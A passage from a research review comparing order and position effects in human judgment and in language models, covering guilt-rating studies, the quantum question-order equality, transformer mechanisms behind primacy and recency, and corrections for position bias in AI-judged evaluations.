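| GPT-4o | Halfway and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Halfway and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

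People and both models showed significant recency effects. Over all trials, the gap was about 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2, which is less than 5% of the scale. These averages are slightly imprecise because the program assigned cases to the models at random, and ratings varied much more between cases than between orders. The study's statistical tests correct for this.

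The human results don't entirely agree with Qiao and Lagnado's. Polish participants who gave one estimate halfway and one at the end showed a gap between orders of 1.77 points, about a fifth of the scale. Qiao and Lagnado's set-by-set group gave estimates at the same two points but showed no significant order effect. Qiao and Lagnado used a single case and online participants, and either choice could have contributed to the difference. Response mode alone therefore doesn't predict how much order will affect people.

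Giving a rating halfway through moved people's final ratings further toward whichever part came last. It lowered their final ratings by 0.54 points when the exonerating part came last and raised them by 0.39 when the incriminating part did. With GPT-4o, the halfway rating raised final ratings in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias and consider it different in kind from the human effect. GPT-5.2's final ratings hardly changed when the exonerating part came last and rose by 0.33 points when the incriminating part did.

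The table suggests that GPT-4o's pattern combines two effects. A halfway rating widened the gap between the two orders in people and in both models, by amounts that did not differ significantly. GPT-4o's guilt ratings also rose overall, which did not happen in people or the other model.

Anchoring on its own halfway rating can't fully explain GPT-4o's result. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, an earlier answer pulled later ones toward it, and a halfway rating could do the same. But that should have narrowed the gap, because a judge who has read only the exonerating part would normally give a low rating, which should then hold down the final one. GPT-4o's final rating rose instead, and by more than in the other order. Bessis and colleagues propose asking an unrelated question halfway through to test whether the effect comes from judging guilt or just from having to respond twice.

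They also tested whether different instructions would remove the order effect. The baseline instruction told the model it was a helpful assistant. The alternatives told it to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason slowly and carefully, or to be prepared to justify its rating with details from the case. Telling GPT-4o to reason slowly and carefully reduced its gap by 0.32 points, about a fifth, and the other two alternatives had no significant effect. Telling GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify its rating increased its gap by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, and the other two had no significant effect. The order effect remained significant for both models with every instruction.

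These results cover only changes in wording. The models had to answer with just a number. The researchers excluded written reasoning because it would have overlapped with the halfway judgments they were studying. None of the instructions told the models that the order was arbitrary.

Without that information, giving somewhat more weight to later statements may be reasonable. Bessis and colleagues suggest that later statements in ordinary language often update or conclude earlier ones, and that speakers may save their strongest evidence for last.

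### Query timing and newer models

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) asked whether the timing of a judgment affects models as it does people. They found that many models had position biases opposite to those of people, and that newer models had stronger biases than their predecessors.

Both findings are hard to reconcile with the guilt ratings, where people and models favored the later evidence whether or not they gave a halfway rating. The halfway rating widened the gap for people and every model. GPT-5.2 also had a smaller gap than GPT-4o both with and without it, so asking for a halfway rating doesn't by itself explain why one study found growing bias and the other shrinking bias.

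The choice of models might explain why the findings differ. Bessis and colleagues compared only two releases from one developer, and these could be exceptions to a trend across many models. The trend may also depend on the task, since the effect of option order on recent models varied widely between tests.

The guilt ratings may also make GPT-5.2 look better than it would on harder material. Its ratings depended more on the case than GPT-4o's did and varied less between trials of the same case. An order effect can be hard to see when a model is confident, as it was in the tests with shuffled passages. Newer models could therefore look stable here and still be strongly biased on evenly balanced cases.

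Researchers could settle the disagreement by giving the same evidence to several generations of models from different developers, asking some for a judgment after each item and others only at the end. Including both clear and evenly balanced cases would show whether firm opinions explain the smaller effect. Until then, GPT-5.2's result is good evidence of improvement between two OpenAI models on six cases, but not of a general trend.

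### Question order and the QQ equality

Surveys show another kind of order effect, in which answering one question changes how people answer the next. In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% said yes to Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when his question came first and 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men was 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

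The combined answers have a surprising regularity. The table leaves out people who didn't answer yes or no to both questions.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Different answers to the two questions** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

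Order changed how many people said yes to each man, but hardly changed how many gave the two men different answers. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", generalizes this. For two yes/no questions A and B, it states that

P(yes to A, no to B) + P(no to A, yes to B)

is the same whether A or B comes first. The rules of probability don't require this, since different people answer in each order.

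Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how people answer questions. The model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1. Each question has a "yes" direction and a "no" direction at right angles to each other, and the probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's direction. Answering turns the arrow to the direction of the answer given, so the person answers the next question from a changed state of mind.

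The equality is easy to derive in two dimensions. Suppose the "yes" directions for A and B are at an angle θ. After either answer to the first question, the probability of giving the opposite answer to the second is sin²θ. This holds in both orders, so the share of differing answers is sin²θ in both. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the angle is 45 degrees, so the share is 50% in either order.

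But the two-dimensional version doesn't fit the poll. Among people who heard the Clinton question first, only 8% of those who said yes to Clinton then said no to Gore, while 38% of those who said no to Clinton then said yes to Gore. In the two-dimensional version, those shares would be equal. With more dimensions they can differ, and Wang and Busemeyer prove that the equality between the two question orders still holds.

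Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on six data sets, and five were consistent with it. The exception was a poll about whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, where the two shares differed by 15 points. Wang and Busemeyer had reason to expect this because the pollsters gave some background on each player before asking about him, so the order of the questions also changed what people knew when they answered. A later study by Wang and colleagues found that the equality held closely across 72 data sets.

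Some of the individual tests are weak. In one of Wang and Busemeyer's laboratory experiments, the shares differed by 7.6 points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with 224 participants. The close match in the large polls is more impressive.

### Why the equality doesn't prove a quantum mechanism

Wang and Busemeyer argued that models based on ordinary probability don't generally predict the equality. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) presents one such model, which explains question-order effects by assuming that respondents believe the answers to the two questions are correlated. Its predictions can violate the equality.

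But some ordinary models do predict it. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves this with a very simple one. With probability r, people repeat their first answer, and otherwise they answer the second question as if it had come first. If p and q are the probabilities of a "yes" to A and B when each comes first, the share of people with differing answers is

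(1 − r) × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

in both orders, because swapping p and q leaves the formula unchanged.

This model comes close to the published Clinton and Gore percentages. With r = 0.4, Gore's 68% would fall to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68, or about 61%, and Clinton's 50% would rise to about 57%. The poll found 60% for Gore and 57% for Clinton.

Repetition still isn't a good general account of how people answer surveys. With r = 0.4, it predicts that 30% of people will give the two men different answers, compared with about 22% in the poll. It also always narrows the gap between the two results, but in a 1995 poll about the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap grew from 21 points to 31, and the equality held there too. Finally, repetition predicts larger order effects when the first answers differ more, but Kang cites a test by Wang and colleagues that found almost no such correlation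 in people.

Kang's proof therefore leaves the quantum model as a possible explanation of the human data, but passing the QQ test can't show that the model is correct for people or for language models. Failing the test rules out the standard quantum model, but not more general models that use quantum mathematics and can violate the equality.

### Testing a language model with the equality

In July 2026, Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were versions of those with the names changed, and five were new. The model received the questions in each pair one after the other in a conversation. Kang inserted each possible answer to the first question in turn and directly read the model's probabilities for the answers to the second. For the 13 pairs with lettered options, Kang also swapped the letters A and B.

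The model satisfied the equality to within two percentage points on five pairs and violated it on 13. But Kang classified 17 of the 18 pairs as saturated, meaning that more than half of the measured probabilities were above 99% or below 1%.

The test is uninformative when a model's answers are nearly certain. If the model always gives the same pair of answers in a given order, the share of pairs whose two answers differ is either 0% or 100% in that order, so the difference between the two orders is either zero or 100 points, whatever process produced the answers. A model that answers no to every question passes with a difference of zero. Averaging over the two assignments of letters also makes a 50-point difference possible, which is no more informative about the process.

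One pair passed despite a large order effect. In one order, the model said yes to both questions with probability 38.7% and no to both with probability 61.3%. In the other order, it always said no to both. The equality held exactly because the model's two answers never differed in either order.

The letters also had a large effect. For a pair from a 1997 survey, the difference in the share of differing answers was −56 points with one assignment of letters and +92 with the other, so the average of +18 is far from both results. Swapping the letters changed whether the model passed on four of the 13 lettered pairs. Kang then asked the model to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll, but seven of the eight pairs in that test were still saturated.

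Human survey percentages come from many people with different opinions, while a single model's probabilities describe how that model answers one prompt. A closer comparison would use many different simulated respondents, or many models, and keep the same mix in both question orders. Kang shows that if every respondent satisfies the equality, the whole group does too. But a group can satisfy it even when individual respondents don't, because violations in opposite directions can cancel, so researchers would also have to report results for each respondent.

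### Similar patterns and shared causes

Studies of people have found many order effects that favor early items and many that favor late ones, so almost any order effect in a model will resemble some human result. For example, later evidence influenced GPT-4o more on the Polish cases, while early impressions persisted among the simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026). Even when people and a model judge the same material, an order effect in the same direction is weak evidence of a common cause. The evidence is weaker still when there are no human results on that material, as with Suttle and Lillis's tests of legal arguments.

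Good performance can also make people and models look alike. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and a broad set of models play the same game. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to identify the biased button. The researchers described each player's memory with a single number, β, unrelated to the β in the belief-adjustment model. When β is zero, all the evidence counts equally. When β is positive, evidence from k rounds ago is weighted by e^(−βk), which produces recency. With β = 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago counts about 37% as much as the latest. Negative values produce primacy.

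People and the best models had values close to zero, while weaker models often had strong primacy or recency. Eight models played both with and without extended reasoning, and reasoning usually brought their values closer to zero and to people's. Equal weighting is correct in this game, so people and the best models could be similar only because both had learned to do the task well. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence of a shared cause.

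Several comparisons have found mistakes that people and models don't share. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which participants judged a man and a woman in connection with different professions. Whether the man or the woman came first had no significant effect on about 600 people, but it had a large effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which varied greatly with the profession. Order accounted for 12% of the relevant variation in Claude's answers and 27% in GPT-4o's, compared with 0.2% in people's. These percentages may exaggerate the contrast, because the same shift will account for a larger share of the variation if a model's answers vary less between runs than people's answers vary between individuals.

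Yin and colleagues also conclude that human and model position biases probably work differently, because some of the preferences they measured, such as favoring the middle option, have no known human equivalent.

Order effects in people and models may have a shared cause. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) looks at a classic business problem in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to order before knowing how many customers will come. People often react too strongly to the latest sales, and the paper suggests that models may do the same because they process text in sequence and learned from human writing. Bessis and colleagues' point about later statements would explain how that could happen. If writers tend to put corrections and conclusions last, people and models could both have learned to give the end of a text more weight.

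Memory is less likely to be a shared cause of order effects in people and models. Hogarth and Einhorn attributed recency in complex tasks partly to the difficulty of remembering earlier evidence, but a language model has the whole prompt available when it answers. A model may still make poor use of the earlier parts, but that would be due to its architecture, which the next section covers, rather than to human forgetting.

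Of the similarities in these studies, the effect of the halfway rating most suggests a shared cause. Adding that rating widened the order effect in people and in both GPT models, and effects with a shared cause would be expected to respond to the same changes. But this is one experiment with two related models, and Cekinmez and colleagues found that the timing of a judgment affected people and models in opposite ways.

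Training a model to imitate human choices doesn't seem to be enough to make it weigh evidence as people do. Guiomar and colleagues also tested the Centaur models, which are Llama models trained further on human behavior in psychology experiments. These models did little better than guessing and, unlike people, showed strong recency. The researchers warn that β is hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random, so the recency finding is uncertain. Training on human choices also differs from learning from human writing, which would reflect any habit of saving conclusions for the end.

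Researchers could test the shared explanation directly by telling people and models that a coin toss decided the order of the evidence. If the recency effect comes from expecting important statements at the end, being told this should reduce the effect in both. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text with the conclusions and corrections moved to the front. If the effect comes from human writing habits, it should weaken or reverse in the second model. The evidence so far shows similar patterns in people and models in some tasks, and a shared cause in human writing is a plausible but untested explanation.

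## Why language models depend on order

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Early and late tokens play different roles in this design, which creates a position bias even before training. Training can then strengthen, weaken or reverse that bias.

### How a transformer reads a prompt

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and updates the list in each layer. In the main update, called attention, the model scores how relevant other tokens are to each token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those tokens. It adds the result to the token's numbers, which carry over from layer to layer through a residual connection. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the numbers at the final position.

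Language models depend on order because of the causal mask and the position encoding. Without either, a transformer couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The causal mask sets the weight on every later token to zero, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This suits a model that writes from left to right, because the later text doesn't exist yet. Position encoding adds information about where each token is. GPT-2 does this by adding a different pattern of numbers at each position. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them.

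The mask alone is enough to make order matter. For example, a prompt that asks the model to choose a drink might have three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "?", represented by the numbers +1, −1 and 0. This simplified model has no position encoding or residual connection, and each layer replaces a token's number with the plain average of that number and those of all earlier tokens.

| Order | Stage | First option | Second option | "?" |
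|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee | Start | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| | After layer 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| | After layer 2 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| Coffee, tea | Start | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| | After layer 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| | After layer 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

After one layer, the question mark has the same number in both orders. The first option's number still includes only that option, but the second option's number now includes both. The next layer averages these numbers, so the first option counts again. The model therefore chooses whichever drink came first, although the question is the same in both prompts.

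### Sources of primacy and recency

In this example, the first token supplies 61% of the final number after two layers and 79% after three. In 2025, Xinyi Wu and colleagues proved that in a transformer with only attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Real models don't behave this way, and *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to residual connections, which the attention-only transformer lacks. If residual connections keep half of each token's old number at every layer in the example, the three tokens' shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now has the least influence, a U-shaped pattern that researchers call "lost in the middle".

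In one theory, the causal mask shifts influence toward early tokens, while residual connections shift it toward late ones. Position encodings that favor nearby tokens shift it further toward late tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory based on attention alone.

The U-shape appears even before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, as expected, because rotating random numbers leaves them random. RoPE may still matter once a model has learned to use it. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a trained Llama 3 model 20 documents and found that the mask generally favored distant content, while RoPE favored nearby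 content. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2025) describes LayerNorm, a routine step that rescales each token's numbers between layers, as another possible source of recency bias.

Trained models also tend to concentrate attention on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, even when those tokens carry little meaning. Attention sinks are a plausible source of primacy, but a judge's prompt usually begins with instructions, so a sink there doesn't directly favor the first answer. Similarly, the recency in Chowdhury's untrained model favors only the last token, which is rarely part of the second answer. Chowdhury reports that training spreads this influence to earlier tokens.

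Giving the first answer extra weight should help a good answer and hurt a bad one. This might explain why the models that Yin and colleagues tested favored the first option when choosing among the best options and the last when choosing among the weakest, though nobody has tested the connection.

### What training contributes

A preference for recent text helps a model if its training often requires it to use recent text. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this idea in *Lost in the Middle* by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch. Each model learned one of three tasks using lists of 64 random nouns.

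| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall the whole list in any order | Primacy: recall started at the beginning |
| Recall only the last one to seven words | Recency |
| Do both | U-shape in GPT-2; Llama started recall from both ends |

Recency follows directly from a task that requires recalling only the end of the list. Primacy is more surprising, because every word matters equally when the task is to recall the whole list. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to an interaction between that task and left-to-right processing. A recurrent network, an older design that also processes words in order, showed strong primacy on the same task, but T5, a transformer whose tokens can use input both before and after them, didn't. T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

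The researchers then disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks. This removed the primacy effect and lowered recall of the whole list, but made no significant difference when the models had to recall only the latest words. The sinks therefore seem to help models retrieve words from the full list. These results come from small models repeating words, while a judge also has to weigh what it retrieves.

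Attention isn't necessary for these effects. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval from prompts of random tokens, so that meaning couldn't explain the results. Falcon-Mamba, which processes text in sequence without attention heads, favored early material, while the transformer Mistral favored late material. But there was no consistent difference between the two kinds of model.

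### Near the context limit

The balance between primacy and recency also depends on how full a model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can process at once) is. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, filling between 6% and 100% of each window, and asked true-or-false questions about the passage.

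The U-shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it. The advantage of the end stayed fairly stable, so models did better the closer the passage was to the end. This helps explain why some earlier studies with very long inputs found no U-shape. It also means that a swap test on two short answers may show the wrong direction of bias for a judge that reads a nearly full window of documents or logs.

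### Predicting a flip and causing one

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested whether a judge's activations (the numbers inside the network) can be used to predict whether its verdict will flip when the order of the answers is swapped. In October 2026, they had three small Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B judge 534 pairs of answers, and recorded each model's activations just before its verdict in one order. They then used a simple classifier, known as a probe, to make the prediction from those activations.

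Given one pair of answers whose verdict flips when their order is swapped and one whose verdict doesn't, the probe ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 85% for Qwen3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that used the judge's stated confidence, its probabilities for the two verdicts, its choice and the answers' lengths scored 51% and 78%. The probes also worked on a different benchmark without retraining. Chance variation probably doesn't explain the flips, because rerunning 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

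Such a probe could identify pairs for evaluators to recheck, but it doesn't show why the verdict flips. The activations might reflect that a pair is difficult without contributing to the judge's preference for a slot. Shaik and colleagues say that their results show prediction, not causal use.

Establishing what causes position bias requires changing a model's activations. In *Opening LLM Judges* (September 2026), Mukherjee and Sitaram did this in 41 open judges by switching off the attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer) that contributed most to the bias. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. A small set of heads therefore causes a substantial part of the bias, but much of it remains without them.

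The same researchers tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched human labels only 46% of the time, even with both orders taken into account. A probe on the same judges' activations matched the labels 69% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. So information in a judge's activations can predict the human label without determining the judge's verdict.

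### Is the bias unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that primacy, anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) and order dependence are mathematically inevitable in models that process text from left to right. Their theorem about primacy makes three assumptions:

1. Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token draws on an earlier one.
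2. The causal mask stops tokens from drawing on later ones.
3. The model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

The theorem's conclusion, that reordering some input will change the model's output, follows from the third assumption alone, since an output that depends on position must change under some reordering. Any model that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" satisfies the conclusion. Understanding language requires this distinction, but the distinction does not imply that swapping two whole answers must change a verdict. The paper's definition of primacy also ignores direction, so a judge that always picked the last answer would count as showing primacy.

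A separate lemma is meant to establish the direction of the order effect by showing that earlier tokens always receive more total attention than later ones. The proof works only if later tokens give equal attention to the two positions being compared. Suppose that in a three-token prompt, the first two tokens attend almost entirely to themselves and the third almost entirely to the second. The second token then receives about twice as much attention as the first, although the model satisfies the lemma's assumptions. Many of the recent judges in the tests of option order also lean toward the second answer.

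The anchoring theorem has a similar gap. Wu and colleagues estimate that in a typical 32-layer transformer, an anchor must contribute at least 3.2 nats (a unit of information) to the output. They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it can't be a minimum for a judge that chooses between two answers, because a verdict with two possible outcomes can contain at most 0.69 nats.

They also tested twelve models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, by moving an anchor through eight sentences. Their formula explained 89% of the variation in the anchor's effect. This fit shows a regular pattern in those models, but it doesn't show that every possible model must have it. In an experiment with 289 people, anchors had more effect when they came before the background information. The paper reports an effect size of 0.52, within its predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but its own averages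 and standard deviations imply an effect size outside that range, about 0.79.

The last theorem concerns the computation needed to remove the bias. Averaging a model's output over every order of n items takes n! runs, which is 2 for two answers but 120 for five. The proof covers only one alternative, letting tokens attend to later ones, and leaves out designs that keep the causal mask but still ignore the order of certain segments.

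*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a transformer with only attention and a causal mask can't learn to restore a shuffled sequence to its original order, because information would have to move from later tokens to earlier ones, which the mask prevents. Restoring the order is only one way to make a model ignore shuffling.

### Designs that ignore the order of marked segments

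*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced set-based prompting, which removes order dependence without averaging or two-way attention. The user marks the segments whose order shouldn't matter. Each segment gets the same starting position number, and its tokens can't attend to the other segments. Text after the segments can attend to all of them.

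In the drinks example, tea would stay at +1 and coffee at −1 in every layer, so the question mark would end at 0 in both orders. Every token still draws only on earlier tokens, and word order within each segment still matters. The model therefore satisfies all three assumptions of *Bias by Necessity*, but swapping the segments can't change its output.

The guarantee lowers accuracy because the model never trained on such input and can't interpret one answer in light of another until it has read both. Accuracy usually stayed within the range that the unmodified model showed across different orders. For Llama 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy was as low as in the worst order. Changing only the mask reduced order effects much more than changing only the position encoding, which suggests that the mask was the larger cause of those effects in these models.

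Wang and colleagues' position-invariant inference lets segments attend to each other in both directions, so the model can still compare them. For each segment, the model ranks the others by relevance and assigns positions from that ranking, so the original order has no effect. With Llama 3 70B as a judge, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.4% on a full benchmark and from 78.9% to 87.6% on its reasoning questions. With Qwen 1.5 72B, one of the other judges, accuracy on the full benchmark fell by about one percentage point.

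Later work mostly adds training. Brown and McIlroy (*Order Independence With Finetuning*, 2025) improved models' accuracy by training them on set-based prompts. Egressy and Stühmer (*Set-LLM*, 2025) combined shared position numbers with a new mask that lets each token use information from tokens before and after it in the same segment. On ARC, a set of science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B model averaged 55.2% but answered only 23.7% of questions correctly in every order. The redesigned model scored 57.8% whatever the order, and 65.0% with extra training. *PEARL* (2025) keeps the ordinary design and trains the model on especially difficult orders, which reduces order effects but doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

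| Design | Extra training | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-based prompting | None | Slightly less computation than usual |
| Position-invariant inference | None | About 2 times as long for pairs, 8 times for 20 documents |
| Set-LLM | Required | One run, but with 32-bit precision |

Set-LLM needs the higher precision because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. Its tests covered only multiple-choice questions, so its value for judging long answers is unknown. Labels can also undo the guarantee, because a prompt that calls the segments "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" gives the model their order.

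All these methods require access to the model's internal computation or its training. People who use a commercial judge through its public interface usually have neither, so they have to account for order effects in the evaluation itself, for example by averaging over both orders.

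## What order dependence does to evaluations graded by AI judges

An evaluation combines many verdicts into one published figure, such as the share of comparisons that a new system wins. A judge's preference for one position can bias that figure or only make it noisier, depending on how the evaluators order the answers.

### From a verdict to a win rate

Suppose a judge compares two equally good systems, A and B, on 1,000 questions, and on each question picks the answer shown first with probability 0.64. The standard error in the table is the typical distance between the result and its expected value.

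| Design | Verdicts | Expected win rate for A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1,000 | 64% | 1.5 points |
| A coin toss decides the order | 1,000 | 50% | 1.6 points |
| Both orders for every question | 2,000 | 50% | 1.1 points |

With A always first, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 67%, so A looks clearly better. Judging 100,000 questions would narrow the interval to 64% plus or minus 0.3 points but would not reduce the error caused by the fixed order. Statisticians call this kind of error bias, and they call the part that shrinks with more data variance. Tossing a coin for each question to decide which system goes first turns the bias into variance, because the judge still favors the first slot but each system benefits equally often on average.

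If only the win rate matters, judging each question in both orders has no great advantage over choosing one order at random. Using the same 2,000 verdicts on 2,000 different questions in random order also gives a standard error of 1.1 points. New questions can even give a more precise estimate. Suppose the judge picks the first slot in both orders on 28% of questions and consistently prefers A on half of the rest and B on the other half. The first slot still wins 64% of verdicts, but judging 1,000 questions in both orders now gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The main benefit of using both orders is that it reveals the flip rate and the slot preference.

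### Rankings and rewards

Many AI leaderboards use Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points, so the fixed order would put two equal systems 100 points apart.

Some evaluations compare every new system with the same baseline, always in the same slot. If the order effect is constant, it helps or hurts all the new systems alike, which distorts their comparison with the baseline but not their ranking among themselves. The ranking can also be distorted if the favored slot depends on the quality of the options, as Yin and colleagues found it did in three small models.

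Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training. The model being trained writes two answers, the judge picks one, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. Because both answers come from the same model, neither position gets better answers on average, so position bias mostly adds noise.

That noise can greatly increase the number of comparisons training needs. Suppose the better answer would win 60% of comparisons if order had no effect. When the order is random and the judge picks the first of two equal answers 64% of the time, the better answer wins 59.2% of comparisons. If the judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, the better answer wins only 53.7%. (Both win rates assume that order adds a constant amount to the log-odds of picking the first answer.) Its margin above 50% has fallen from 10 points to 3.7, so training needs about seven times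 as many comparisons for an equally clear signal.

Shuffling the answers also doesn't change the order of material within each answer, which the model being trained controls. If the judge gives extra weight to the last paragraph, training might teach the model to put its most impressive claim there.

### Judging both orders and averaging

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, state the most common correction exactly. Let p₁(A, B) be the judge's probability for the first answer when A comes first and B second. The averaged probability that A is better is

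p̄(A) = ½ × [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)]

If the judge gives A 0.9 when A is first, and gives B 0.7 and A 0.3 when B is first, A's average is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.6, and A wins. The result is the same whichever answer the evaluators label A. Averaging over both orders takes two calls per pair and assumes that the two slot effects cancel.

Li and colleagues tested averaging on JEV, the typed decision model from the earlier tests, with 1,850 pairs of answers from two benchmarks that label the better answer. Averaging raised accuracy from 89.89% to 90.65%, a gain of 0.76 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 1.57).

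The gain is small because averaging can affect only the pairs on which JEV's verdict changed with the order. The published percentages imply that there were only 95 of these, while JEV was right in both orders on 1,621 pairs and wrong in both on 134. Averaging got about 56 of the 95 right, slightly better than chance, compared with 42 in the original order.

Averaging also makes some judges' confidence more informative. Li and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Averaging raised this chance from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it stayed near 0.86 for JEV. About half of Gemini's flips occurred at a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with only 3 of JEV's 95 flips.

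Evaluators using a judge like JEV might do better to send uncertain pairs to a stronger model. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, JEV passed 31.5% to GPT-6 Astra. The combination scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

Averaging over both orders also makes real differences look smaller. If A would win 70% of comparisons without an order effect, its averaged win rate is 68.7% with the judge from the worked example and 58% with the judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time. Comparing win rates from judges with different order effects can therefore mislead, even when each evaluation used both orders.

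### Counting a flip as a tie

Some evaluators call a pair a tie when its two verdicts disagree. If a tie counts as half a win, this gives the same win rate as averaging the verdicts, because each answer won once. Dropping the ties gives a different figure. The invented judge from the start of this report kept its verdict on 140 of 200 pairs. If system A won 80 of those, its win rate is 110/200, or 55%, when the 60 ties count as half-wins, and 80/140, or 57%, when they are dropped.

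Counting a flipped verdict as a tie assumes that the two answers are about equally good. When the judge strongly favors one position, this also hides real differences in quality. Suppose three answers have qualities of 3, 2 and 1, and the judge adds 1.5 to whichever comes first. The verdict flips between the best and middle answers, and between the middle and worst, but the best beats the worst in both orders. The evaluation would then report two ties and a win that contradicts them.

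Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that most contradictions between pairwise verdicts involve ties of this kind. One of their remedies adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over the two orders and takes the largest total:

| Outcome | X first | Y first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X wins | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Tie | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Y wins | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

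In this invented case the verdict flips, but X wins on the total because the judge was more confident in the first order. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the TrustJudge methods reduced the share of answer sets with contradictory verdicts from 15.2% to 4.4%. Exact agreement with the reference verdicts also improved, but part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counted any tie as wrong when the reference verdict had a winner. The method needs the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

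### Averaging over several orders of a list

A judge that picks the best of four answers can see them in 24 orders. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, used seven. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged 300 items from a benchmark, choosing the most factually reliable of four answers. Each answer's final score combines its results from all seven orders, on a scale from 0 to 100:

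final score = 0.50 × average score + 0.25 × average rank points + 0.20 × share of first places + 0.05 × share of runs that rated its caution appropriate

The answer with the highest final score wins. Other reasonable weights gave similar accuracy, so the exact formula matters little.

| Procedure | Calls per item | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 86.00% | 86.33% |
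| The same order seven times | 7 | 86.00% | 86.67% |
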